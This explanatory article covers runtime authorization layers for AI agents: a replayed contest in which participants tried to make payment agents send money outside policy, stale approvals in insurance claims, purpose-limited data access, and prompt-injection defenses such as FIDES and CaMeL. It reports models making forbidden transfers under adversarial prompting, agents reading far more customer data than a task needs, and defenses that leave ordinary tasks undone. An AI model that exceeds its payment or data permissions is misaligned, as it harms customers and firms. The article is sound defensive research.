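The attempts came from a public contest between March and August 2026, which offered prizes totalling 6,500 dollars for getting a payment agent to send money outside its policy. Uchibeke discarded empty submissions and a few with personal information, leaving 4,371 attempts from 1,128 sessions, where each session was one participant's independent try. The study replayed the attempts on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the participant's last message and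 once with the full sequence of messages. It ran both versions with the model alone and again with the check, using the same model, prompt and settings. Of 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

The contest had five levels. Level 1 permitted any recipient. Level 2 had three permitted recipients and a limit of $2,500. Levels 3 and 4 each had one permitted recipient, lower limits and a daily cap, and Level 4 also required an audit code and protection against duplicates. Level 5 permitted no payments. The comparison uses only Levels 2 to 4 because only they had both permitted and forbidden recipients.

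| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a transfer to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The two columns have different totals because some runs with the check did not finish. Among the 68,970 pairs that finished in both conditions, 105 forbidden transfers occurred with the model alone and none with the check. The models requested payments at almost the same rate in both conditions, so the check did not work by making them more cautious. The check evaluated 25,640 transfers at these levels and refused 187, of which 148 were addressed to a forbidden recipient. The other 39 had an invalid amount, exceeded a limit or lacked an audit code.

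A count of zero does not establish a rate of zero. If a share p of sessions led to a forbidden transfer, the probability of finding none in n independent sessions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The runs with the check drew on 790 sessions, so the upper bound is

3 / 790 = 0.38 per cent per session.

If the true rate were above this, the probability of seeing at least one forbidden transfer would have been about 95 per cent or more. Treating all 69,297 runs as independent would give a much lower bound of 0.0043 per cent, but many runs replay the same participant's messages, so they are not independent. Without the check, all 140 forbidden transfers came from just 24 sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of them. Counted by session, as the bound is, the models alone failed in 24 of 790 sessions,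 or about 3 per cent.

The formula behind the 0.38 per cent figure suits this kind of software poorly, because it treats a forbidden transfer as a chance event. A correct check against a list refuses an unlisted account every time, whatever the participant wrote. A forbidden transfer could still result from a programming error, a wrong entry in the list or a payment that never reaches the check, and thousands more sessions of the same kind would reveal little about the last two. Uchibeke accepts that authorization layers fail in such ways, and calls the zero at Level 5 structural, since a policy that permits no payments refuses all of them. Much the same applies to Levels 2 to 4. The experiment shows that the software applied its rules as written, and that models without it sometimes broke them.

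The software in the test also differed from the company's published policy. At Level 4 it required an additional code in the payment memo, so the zero at that level is not evidence about the published policy.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfer even without the check, but that is weak evidence that a firm using one of them would be safe without it. Uchibeke says the contest offered modest prizes and does not show what a more determined person could achieve. The attempts that worked also varied from model to model, and none worked on more than five. With the check, the firm can read its own recipient list and know which accounts are excluded.

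### The payments that went through

With the check in place, 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4 still ended with a payment to a permitted recipient. Each run began with a contestant trying to get money out of the bank, but some of the payments may still have been legitimate. Nearly all of them occurred at Level 4, where the instructions told the agent to process documented transfers to the approved recipient, and 809 of the 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request one. Uchibeke did not determine which payments were legitimate. The check could not establish this either, because it compared recipients, amounts and codes and had no information about whether anyone was owed the money.

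The finance agent's invoice has the same problem. If the supplier never delivered the goods, a payment of $48,000 to its real account still satisfies the recipient list and both limits. The firm can add a rule that matches the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, as accounts departments already do. This makes the check much better, but it is still limited to what those records contain, and a delivery record can show that a pallet arrived but not that the parts on it work.

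The study also does not show how often the rules would stop a legitimate payment, because it included no ordinary customers. The check allowed 99.3 per cent of the transfers it evaluated, but Uchibeke warns against reading this as a measure of accuracy.

### Permission in a form the rule cannot use

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on false alarms. It proposes that an agent's provider write its promises as code and put up a deposit that compensates the user if the agent breaks one. The checks examine the record after the agent has acted, so they don't prevent violations. But the promises include permitted recipients, payment caps and limits on repeated actions, and an authorization layer that applied the same rules before each action would make many of the same mistakes.

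The researchers tested the promises on three sets of simulated tasks covering banking, travel, retail and office work. The rules raised a false alarm in 20 of the 298 runs with no violation, or 6.7 per cent. This rose to 22 runs, or 7.4 per cent, after the researchers changed two of the test systems to record more structured information.

In 15 of those 22 runs, the user had authorized the recipient only in free text. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The rule flagged the email because the address was missing from the structured list of recipients, even though the agent was doing what the user had asked. A layer enforcing this rule would have stopped the email, and it would also block a payment to a landlord whose account number appears only in a message.

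One of the 15 alarms was still useful, because the agent in that run also sent money to a placeholder where the account number should have been, and the rule flagged that too. The remaining seven false alarms came from rules that were more literal than the policy behind them. For example, one policy told the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company. When a user asked the agent to share a specific file, it did so without opening it. The rule flagged a violation, but the three language models that labelled the run did not. The models' labels are also imperfect, matching human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs from the two sets of tasks they labelled.

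If a model read the conversation and added the wife's address to the list, authorization would again depend on a model's interpretation, which a written rule is supposed to avoid. Hua and colleagues recommend recording permission as structured data when the user gives it, for instance by asking her to approve the exact action. With the added information, the rules also detected 79.8 per cent of the runs that contained a real violation, up from 63.6 per cent with the original records. AP2's mandates follow the same approach for purchases. The drawback is that the user has another screen to read, and if she has to approve every recipient separately, she may find the agent of little use.

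### Who bears the loss

If an agent exceeds its instructions and the money has gone, the rules that apply in the United States depend first on how the agent paid. A legal alert published by Mondaq, which carries briefings from law firms, describes three sets of rules.

| Payment | Governing rule | Effect when the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E | The law presumes the transfer authorized if the consumer gave the agent her credentials |
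| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | Actual, implied or apparent authority is enough, which arguably includes an agent that goes too far |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Suppose a consumer tells her agent to spend at most 100 dollars on shoes, and it spends 199 from her bank account. She will have difficulty recovering the extra 99 dollars from the bank unless she had already notified it that the agent was no longer authorized, or the bank breached its own security procedures.

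A credit card gives the buyer more grounds for dispute, because Regulation Z lets her dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The card issuer must credit her account after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. According to the alert, some buyers who simply dislike what the agent chose are likely to frame their complaint as one of these disputes. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

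Under Article 4A, a payment order can bind a business even though nobody authorized it. If the finance agent holds the firm's banking credentials and sends 48,000 dollars to the wrong account, the request may pass the bank's security procedure because the credentials are genuine. Between the firm and the bank, the firm then generally bears the loss. The firm therefore has a strong reason to run its own check before the request goes out, since the bank has no duty under this rule to know which invoices the agent was supposed to pay.

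The card networks add requirements by contract. According to the alert, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what she delegated, and keep records. A provider that complies will probably avoid the network's fines, but a customer can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding her instructions.

The law is least settled on disputes between a user and the agent's provider. The alert finds that the statutes leave these disputes to common-law principles, applied case by case, and that the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) expresses more confidence that existing law can allocate liability, and identifies proof of delegated authority as the main thing missing. GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identifiers for companies,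 proposes a credential built on its own system to supply that proof. The two positions overlap, because a court deciding case by case needs this kind of evidence. But better proof that the user set a 1,000-dollar limit won't determine whether the agent was also supposed to avoid seats at the back.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2's mandates as a durable record of consent. Such a record can protect a buyer whose agent spent more than she authorized, but it can also weaken her complaint about a purchase that met every condition she approved.

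### Authorized in three senses

A payment is technically authorized if the runtime check allows it, and legally authorized if the law treats the customer as bound by it. A payment can be technically authorized, legally authorized or wanted by the customer without being either of the other two.

A buyer might tell her bank on Monday that the agent may no longer pay for anything, even though the mandate she signed doesn't expire until Friday. If no one updates the check, it will allow a payment on Wednesday that she did not want and that, on the alert's account of Regulation E, she has grounds to dispute. The reverse happens if the agent pays by a route outside the check. The payment breaks the firm's rules and the check never allowed it, but it may still bind the firm because the bank received valid credentials. The husband's email to his wife was wanted, and the person entitled to permit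 it had clearly done so, but it failed the technical test.

In the alert's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every preference the traveller selected but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. A runtime authorization layer would allow the booking, and the bank or card issuer would probably treat the payment as authorized. She could still argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition of her request. The provider could add a minimum connection time to its list of preferences, but other unstated conditions would remain. It could instead show her the full terms before every purchase, which the alert describes as more effective at reducing disputes, though this would make the product less attractive.

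## Claims and approvals that go out of date

A payment mandate can remain valid after the buyer has changed her mind. Insurance claims leave more time for this kind of mismatch, because surveyors, contractors and the policyholder may add documents to a file for weeks. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claims agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim at 4,800 dollars, but before the insurer pays it, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, which requires senior review. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the insurer can no longer rely on it.

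Bhadane and colleagues call this the evaluation-execution gap, the period between judging an action and carrying it out, when the facts, the evidence, the policy or someone's authority may change. Two of the four authors use addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the remedy they propose. The problem is real regardless, and it can hurt the claimant as well as the insurer. If the old payment went through and closed the claim, the household would receive 2,400 dollars less than the new estimate.

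The proposed remedy starts by distinguishing an approval from an allowance. An approval is a recorded decision, by a person or an authorized agent, that something may be done. An allowance is the authorization layer's current permission to carry it out. The approval of 4,800 dollars stays on file, but the layer can withdraw the allowance at any time before payment.

### What an approval covers

The simplest safeguard binds an approval to the exact parameters of the action. In the method described in UT Austin's computer science lecture *Authorization you build*, the software writes out the intended action in full and calculates a digest of the text, which works like the hash in AP2's mandates. A person reads the text and approves that digest. The approval also contains the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a random number that the software accepts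 only once. If the amount or the account number changes after approval, the digest no longer matches and the software refuses the payment.

This would stop someone from turning 4,800 dollars into 48,000, but it would not necessarily stop the outdated payout. The agent still proposes sending 4,800 dollars to the same household, so the digest still matches. Only the estimate changed, and it is not a parameter of the payment. A short expiry helps only if the new estimate arrives after the approval expires, and an insurer that pays claims in a weekly batch can't use a 15-minute limit.

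UT Austin therefore includes preconditions in the approved text, and the software checks them again just before it acts. In the lecture's example, an agent may publish a makeup quiz only if no student has attempted it and nobody has published it already. The insurer could add the condition that the current estimate is still 4,800 dollars, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

Bhadane and colleagues tie the approval to everything the decision relied on. When the layer allows the payout, it stores a "decision read set", which lists each fact, rule and authority it used, with the value and version at the time. Here, the set includes the estimate, the 5,000-dollar threshold, the version of the claims policy, the agent's authority and the required documents. A change to any of them cancels the approval.

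A check at the moment of payment would also detect that the loss now exceeds 5,000 dollars, as the authors acknowledge. Their second example makes a better case for the more elaborate method. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and approves cover for property worth 8.2 million dollars. An inspector then reports a fourth exception. The property's value has not changed and the senior approval is still on file, so a check of only those two facts would let the agent issue the policy. The layer can establish that the underwriter never considered the fourth exception only if it has a record of what she reviewed. Similarly, a senior adjuster might approve a water damage claim based on three photographs before a fourth arrives showing rot that predates the leak.

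The read set includes only the dependencies that people have defined. If an adjuster relied on a phone call that was never entered in the system, later news about that call will not cancel the allowance. The insurer could cancel the allowance after any change to the file, but this creates much unnecessary work. Bhadane and colleagues tested this approach on five scripted cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. Cancelling on any change caused 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary cancellations, while the narrower method caused none. The researchers had chosen which events were relevant, so the test does not show whether an insurer could identify all its dependencies.

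### How a new estimate cancels the allowance

In this design, the revised estimate stops the payout as follows:

1. The first estimate of 4,800 dollars enters a log that accepts new events but never deletes or alters old ones.
2. The agent proposes the payout. The layer checks the amount, the agent's authority, the required documents, the policy version and whether the insurer could reverse the payment or make up for it afterwards. It allows the payout and stores the values it used, along with its position in the log.
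3. The new estimate of 7,200 dollars enters the log. The read set includes the estimate, so the layer marks its earlier decision as out of date.
4. The layer evaluates the payout again, finds that it needs senior review, and escalates it.
5. The payment connector, a program that holds the credentials for making payments, asks whether the allowance is still current. It is not, so the connector holds the money.
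6. A senior reviewer decides, and the decision enters the log. The layer checks every requirement again before issuing a new allowance.

The rule can be written compactly. If the layer issued an allowance at log position k after reading the inputs R, the allowance is current at a later position n only if

no event at positions k + 1, …, n changes anything in R.

A relevant change voids the allowance even if it is later reversed. If the surveyor discovers that 7,200 was a typing error and restores the estimate of 4,800, the old allowance remains void because the log still contains the change. The layer has to make a new decision, but it can do so without a person because the amount is again below the limit. An unrelated event, such as a new phone number for the claimant, does not void the allowance.

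A policy change has the same effect as a factual change. If the insurer lowers the agent's limit to 4,000 dollars before the payment goes out, the layer must decide again, using whichever version of the policy applies to claims already in progress. The log must also record the expiry of a document or permission as an event, or the layer may continue to rely on one that has expired.

### Why the last check and the payment must be one step

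Suppose the connector confirms the allowance at two o'clock and sends the payment two seconds later. If the new estimate enters the log in between, the payment is wrong even though the check was correct when it ran. Checking again one second later would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore require the final check and the payment instruction to form a single step that no relevant event can interrupt. The new estimate then enters the log either before the check, causing it to fail, or after the instruction has gone out. New events can be made to wait briefly while the connector checks and sends, or the receiving system can reject any instruction based on an old version of the claim, much as Chen's signed tokens fail when the underlying data change. An insurer can build this version check into its own payment ledger, but its bank would not normally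 have access to the claim file.

The paper proves that every irreversible or externally binding action under the layer's control is backed by a decision that is still current when the action is sent. The proof assumes that all such actions pass through the layer, every relevant event reaches the log in time, the stored records and rules remain intact, and nothing comes between the last check and the instruction. The proof is short given these assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in making them true.

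Timely reporting is hardest to guarantee in claims. If a surveyor finishes the higher estimate on Monday but uploads it on Wednesday, a payment on Tuesday satisfies the theorem. The facts can also change after the instruction leaves the insurer and before the money arrives. The layer cannot prevent that payment, so the insurer has to correct it afterwards.

### Eight failure modes

Bhadane and colleagues list an outdated approval as one of eight failure modes. They illustrate most of the eight with the commercial property application, but each has an equivalent in claims.

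| Failure mode | Example in claims | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized commitment | A junior adjuster approves a payout that requires a senior one | Escalate to someone with the authority |
| Stale-decision execution | The agent uses the 4,800-dollar approval after the estimate rises | Hold the payout and decide again; seek recovery if the money has gone |
| Incomplete-evidence discharge | The agent proposes a payout before the required repair estimate arrives | Ask for the missing evidence |
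| Ungrounded discharge | The agent attributes the damage to a burst pipe, but the plumber's report on file describes a slow leak | Escalate if the action is irreversible; otherwise monitor or escalate |
| Prohibited commitment | The agent proposes paying a sanctioned company, which nobody at the insurer may approve | Deny |
| Inconsistent-rule adjudication | The approval limit changed while the claim was open, and no rule determines which limit applies | Pause until someone settles the question |
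| Narrative capture | The agent's summary, "minor water damage", replaces three separate findings in the file | Store facts and the agent's statements separately, so that a summary cannot overwrite a finding |
| Governance bypass | An employee pays the claim through an old system that the layer does not cover | None at the time; restrict credentials and look for unmatched payments |

For the first six, the layer has the proposed action and the case record, so it can choose a response. Narrative capture corrupts that record, and in a bypass the layer never receives the action. When an action has several problems, the layer applies the most restrictive response.

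The authors call the list exhaustive only for the kind of workflow step they define. It leaves out infrastructure faults, attacks as such, and duties that nobody wrote into the policy. For example, if an insurer forgets to encode a rule about vulnerable claimants, the layer won't enforce it.

### A replay of 42 scripted cases

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, using scripted proposals instead of a live agent. Each case lists the events in a workflow, the applicable rules and the expected outcome. Specified failures occur in 27 of the cases, and the other 15 contain none. They compared their design with a version that judges each proposal only once.

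| Result | Judged once | Checked again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before execution | 0 | 14 |
| Effects compensated after they occurred | 0 | 1 |
| Failures already present in the proposal and caught | 8 | 8 |
| Adverse external effects, out of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |
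| Actions escalated to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |

In the case that required compensation, the facts changed after a valid instruction had gone out but before it took effect. The authors rightly count this case separately from the 14 actions that the layer held.

The difference between 0 and 15 follows almost entirely from the set-up, since a system that never checks again cannot detect that an approval has gone out of date. The authors also wrote the rules, the events and the correct answers, so the replay shows that the software behaves as specified under those rules. It does not measure how often approvals go out of date at a real insurer, or how many bad payouts the layer would prevent there. The authors acknowledge this and add that a policy check at the moment of payment, which they did not test, could detect many of the same changes.

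The paper labels only five of the 15 approvals that became invalid as simply out of date. In the other ten, the change exposed a more specific problem: authority in three, which rule applied in three, evidence in two, an unsupported assessment in one, and a prohibited action in one. A reminder that "the file has changed" is therefore less useful than a statement of what is now wrong with the payout.

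The increase in escalations, from 11.6 to 32.6 per cent of proposed actions, matters more to an insurer than the perfect detection score. The figures come from scripted cases and do not measure the normal workload, but the reason for the increase would also apply in practice, because some cancelled allowances need a person to decide again. In the clean case that the layer held, the amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit, so the repeat decision added work and reached the same result as the original.

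### A complete file and a wrong decision

The layer can establish that the required evidence is present and has a recorded source, and that the agent's conclusions agree with the recorded facts. Bhadane and colleagues have a person decide whether those conclusions are correct, which the layer cannot establish.

Suppose a home insurance policy covers sudden leaks but excludes gradual ones. The file contains photographs, a repair estimate and a plumber's report that describes a sudden leak. The agent proposes a payout, and its reasoning agrees with the report. If the leak was actually gradual, the authorization layer allows a payout that the policy does not cover. If the plumber wrongly described a sudden leak as gradual, the same checks support a refusal that denies the household money it is owed. Even a complete file cannot settle a dispute over what "sudden" means, because that is a question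 of contract interpretation.

Errors can also enter before the authorization layer runs. Software that extracts figures from documents might read $7,200 as $1,200, and the layer would then allow the payout without senior review. Replaying the decision would produce the same wrong result every time. Recording the source of the figure makes the mistake easier to trace, but someone still has to compare the figure with the document.

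### Claims that nobody pays

A claims agent can also do harm by leaving a valid claim untouched. It then proposes no action, so the layer has nothing to check. Schneider's theorem implies that halting the agent would not make it pay the claim either. Bhadane and colleagues include lack of progress in their definition of an operational failure, but none of their layer's seven responses forces the agent to act on a neglected claim.

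An insurer can close part of this gap by treating refusals as actions. Before the agent sends a refusal letter or closes a file, the layer can require a stated reason, the relevant evidence and approval from someone with authority. The insurer can also record deadlines as events, so that a claim with no decision after 30 days goes to a supervisor, who still has to decide it.

The layer can also add to the delay by holding valid payouts for review. If an insurer measures success only by wrong payouts prevented, a layer that holds every claim will get a perfect score. The insurer also needs to track how long claims stay open and how often appeals overturn its refusals. It has to get both figures from the claims system, because the layer's records omit any claim on which the agent never acted.

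### What insurance regulators expect

US state insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In its model bulletin on AI, NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that laws on unfair claims settlement apply however they reach a decision. At a minimum, their decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. A runtime layer cannot establish that a decision is accurate, so an insurer can follow every check in its system and still break the law.

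Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program governing its AI systems, including those used for claim administration and payment. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the program. Its controls should reflect how much a decision could harm consumers and how much people take part in the final decision. The program should also cover systems bought from vendors, including a runtime authorization layer if it counts as an AI system or part of one. Examiners may ask for the program, the policies behind it, and information about a particular system and its outcomes.

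The NAIC model bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues its own version. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, while California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC, 2026). Adoption does not show that regulators enforce the bulletin, and in spring 2025 Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin* found no sign yet of significant enforcement.

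Regulators have since worked on a standard set of questions for examiners. NAIC minutes describe a pilot in 12 states that began in March 2026 and was to continue through September. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the project before it started. The August draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* asks insurers to count their AI systems by area, with a separate row for claims, and to explain how they assess autonomy and reversibility. Regulators can choose whether to use its exhibits, and its questions about the written program are not meant to add requirements to that program.

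A later draft, version 7.0, puts more emphasis on human review. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to evaluate the AI tool, and whether override and escalation rates show that the process works. The working group planned to present this version for adoption at NAIC's meeting on November 14–17, 2026. A runtime layer could supply the escalation rate and a record of who overrode what. But a low override rate could mean that the agent's proposals are good or that reviewers accept them without much thought.

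Version 7.0 also lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That reasoning fits pricing better than claims, because a $5,000 limit on an agent's authority to approve payouts would not normally appear in a rate filing. An examiner would have good reason to ask about the limit even if regulators excluded the system.

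California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide. An insurer can enforce part of this by having the authorization layer block any such denial that lacks a decision from a suitably licensed clinician. The layer can verify the licence and the signature, but not whether the clinician studied the patient's file, which was the central issue in the controversy over Cigna's bulk reviews.

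The ban on delay also limits what the authorization layer may do. If the layer holds a request for treatment because a model flags the treatment as possibly unnecessary, software has arguably delayed the treatment on grounds of medical necessity, even if a clinician approves the request the following week.

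## Customer data and the purpose of access

A customer asks an online shop where her parcel is, and the AI support agent has to read her account to answer. It fetches all 40,000 customer accounts, picks out hers and sends a correct reply. The agent's role lets it read any account, so a role check would allow all of these reads, but her question justified only one. The other 39,999 accounts are now in the model's context, and a later mistake could put data from some of them into a reply to another customer.

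SC Media gives a similar example, in which an agent has to find one user's sales opportunities but tries to retrieve everyone's and then filter them. The article relies entirely on Saviynt, which sells a gateway that checks such requests, and includes no figures on how often agents do this.

Tying data access to a purpose is older than AI agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, distinguishes role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as "support", from purpose-based access control, which compares the reason for an access with the reason for collecting the data. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes early "Hippocratic" databases, which tagged data with permitted purposes at collection and filtered queries against them. Byun and Li later arranged purposes in hierarchies so that, for example, permission to use an address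 for customer support could also cover a delivery enquiry.

### From the query to the reply

The simplest control limits the fields and rows that a query may return. For a delivery enquiry, the shop could let the agent receive only the name, address, order number and delivery status for one account. The layer would refuse a request for all accounts, whatever the agent planned to do with the result. The limit has to apply to what the database sends the agent, because the agent's final reply contained only one customer's details. A limit per query also needs a running count of the different customers the agent looks up during a task, just as the refund limit needed a running total.

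Even with a limit of one row, an agent could read the wrong row, so the layer needs a declared task to compare with the query. When the customer's message arrives, the shop's ticketing system could open a task that names her account and classifies her message as a delivery enquiry. The layer would then refuse a query for a different account, or for a field that the shop has not listed for delivery enquiries. If the agent declared its own task instead, the layer would be relying on the model it is supposed to check.

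Someone still has to work out which permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a classifier to predict them all from the task description before the agent starts, so that a compromised agent cannot influence the prediction. It contrasts this with Conseca, which writes a new policy each time the agent attempts an action. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a component that sends only the data needed for a task to an agent created for that task, and asks a person before releasing more.

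Redaction works on the result of the query. The layer can mask all but the last four digits of a card number before the agent receives the account. This is useful when an old database can return only whole records. Redaction works less well on free text, because software can recognise a card number by its pattern more easily than it can tell that "back from hospital on Friday" is health information.

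The last control governs where the data may go next. Tallam's ban on outside messages after a confidential read would be too broad for a support agent, which reads private data and writes to customers all day. The shop needs a rule that depends on whose data the agent has read and who will receive the reply.

### Labels on a reply

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate and information-flow control as a way of following data through a system. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything the agent produces from it inherits a label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies this approach to agents.

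In the simplest scheme, every label is either "public" or "secret", and an output inherits the strictest label among its inputs. A more useful label lists the people who may read the data. Suppose the customer, the support team and the courier may read her order record, while only the support team and the fraud team may read an internal note about a suspicious payment. If the agent writes a summary from both, only those on both lists may read it:

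{customer, support, courier} ∩ {support, fraud team} = {support}.

The label on the summary is stricter than the label on either source. Before the agent sends the summary, the layer applies a release rule that requires every recipient to be on the summary's list of readers. The customer is not, so the layer blocks the message. If the agent writes a new reply from the order record alone, without the note in its context, the customer is on that reply's list of readers, so the layer allows it.

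The same rule can block a reply from the agent that fetched every account. If the reply inherits the labels of all 40,000 accounts, no customer is on every list, so the layer stops it even though it mentions only one person. By then the agent has read the data, so row limits are still needed alongside labels.

Labels can also block harmless messages. The layer cannot reliably trace which inputs influenced a model's output, so it treats the output as if all of them did, even when the summary contains nothing from the fraud note. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool by name without reading the contents. A separate model with no tools can read the contents and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such an answer because it can carry so little information.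 That reasoning works better for hidden instructions than for leaks, because even a one-bit answer can reveal something the shop would not want to release, such as whether a customer is under investigation for fraud.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Untrusted data may contain a prompt injection, which is text written to steer the model that reads it. If such text could have influenced the choice of an action, the layer can refuse the action.

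Labels restrict direct flows of data, but an outsider may still infer something from which actions the agent takes. This protection also depends on somebody labelling the sources correctly. If the fraud note carries the same label as the order record, the release rule allows the summary.

### CaMeL and unfinished tasks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the two kinds of work more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). One model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted material such as emails. The software that runs the program tracks the source of each value and checks the security policies before every tool call. An email can affect which of the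 program's branches runs but cannot add a step.

This protection can leave the user's work undone. Several groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) also found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs in which the agent failed to finish the user's task. That paper also presents a rival system, and its tests used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which did not reliably write the programs CaMeL needs.

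Stronger models help, but the policies still greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), another paper that presents a competitor, ran CaMeL with four recent models on 21 Slack tasks without attacks. The models completed between 13 and 17 tasks with the policies off, and between four and six with them on. The competitor also completed fewer tasks with policies, eight to ten compared with 14 to 18 without them. For a shop considering such a design, the release rules may matter as much as the choice of model.

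Task completion may be an unfair measure, however, if the alternative is an agent that must ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such defences have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, but they also count the approvals saved. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, assumed that people would approve necessary actions and stop harmful ones.

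Kolluri and colleagues also note that labels do not protect against a model misunderstanding the task. An agent might read the wrong customer's account because two people share a name, even if every label is correct. FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user as trusted, which suits an employee's assistant better than a support agent that takes requests from anyone who writes in. For a support agent, the shop would have to supply the trusted instruction itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted data.

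The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's authors, found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system, because one agent's untrusted data can become another's trusted instruction. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 per cent when the agents also kept data and instructions apart in their messages to each other. They ran the tests without release policies, so the figures do not measure how well the system prevents improper disclosure.

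### Why purpose is harder to check than an amount

A purpose is harder to check than a refund limit because it is usually stated in a sentence that has to be interpreted. Suresh Sridharan of Saviynt gave SC Media the example of "clean up my folders", which could mean organizing the folders or deleting them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that ordinary software has a developer who can write an access policy, whereas an agent may have only a user who describes a task and knows little about security. It suggests inferring the policy from the user's request or having administrators write one.

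An inference can easily be wrong. A customer might write, "My order never came and I think you charged me twice." If the layer classifies this as a delivery enquiry, it blocks the payment records the agent needs. If it classifies every mention of a charge as a billing enquiry, it may open payment records for many questions that do not require them. A menu on the contact form would give the layer a structured answer, but customers can choose the wrong item.

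The purpose can also change during the task. The agent may discover that the parcel was on a van that broke down with 60 other orders on board. Reading those orders was unjustified when the customer wrote, but it may now be the best way to warn the people affected. Fixing permissions at the start will block this work, while letting the agent extend its own task gives up much of the protection. The shop could require an employee to open a new task for the van, with its own list of orders and fields, though this would add some delay.

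### When users write the rules

Asking people in advance what they want avoids having to infer it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents without professional software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the stated tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

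One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

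The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, stopping about 40 per cent of unnecessary actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group asked to approve every action and 54 per cent in the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap with the group that approved each action was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model group was 14.5 points, but it did not remain statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

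Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then often approved the action. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

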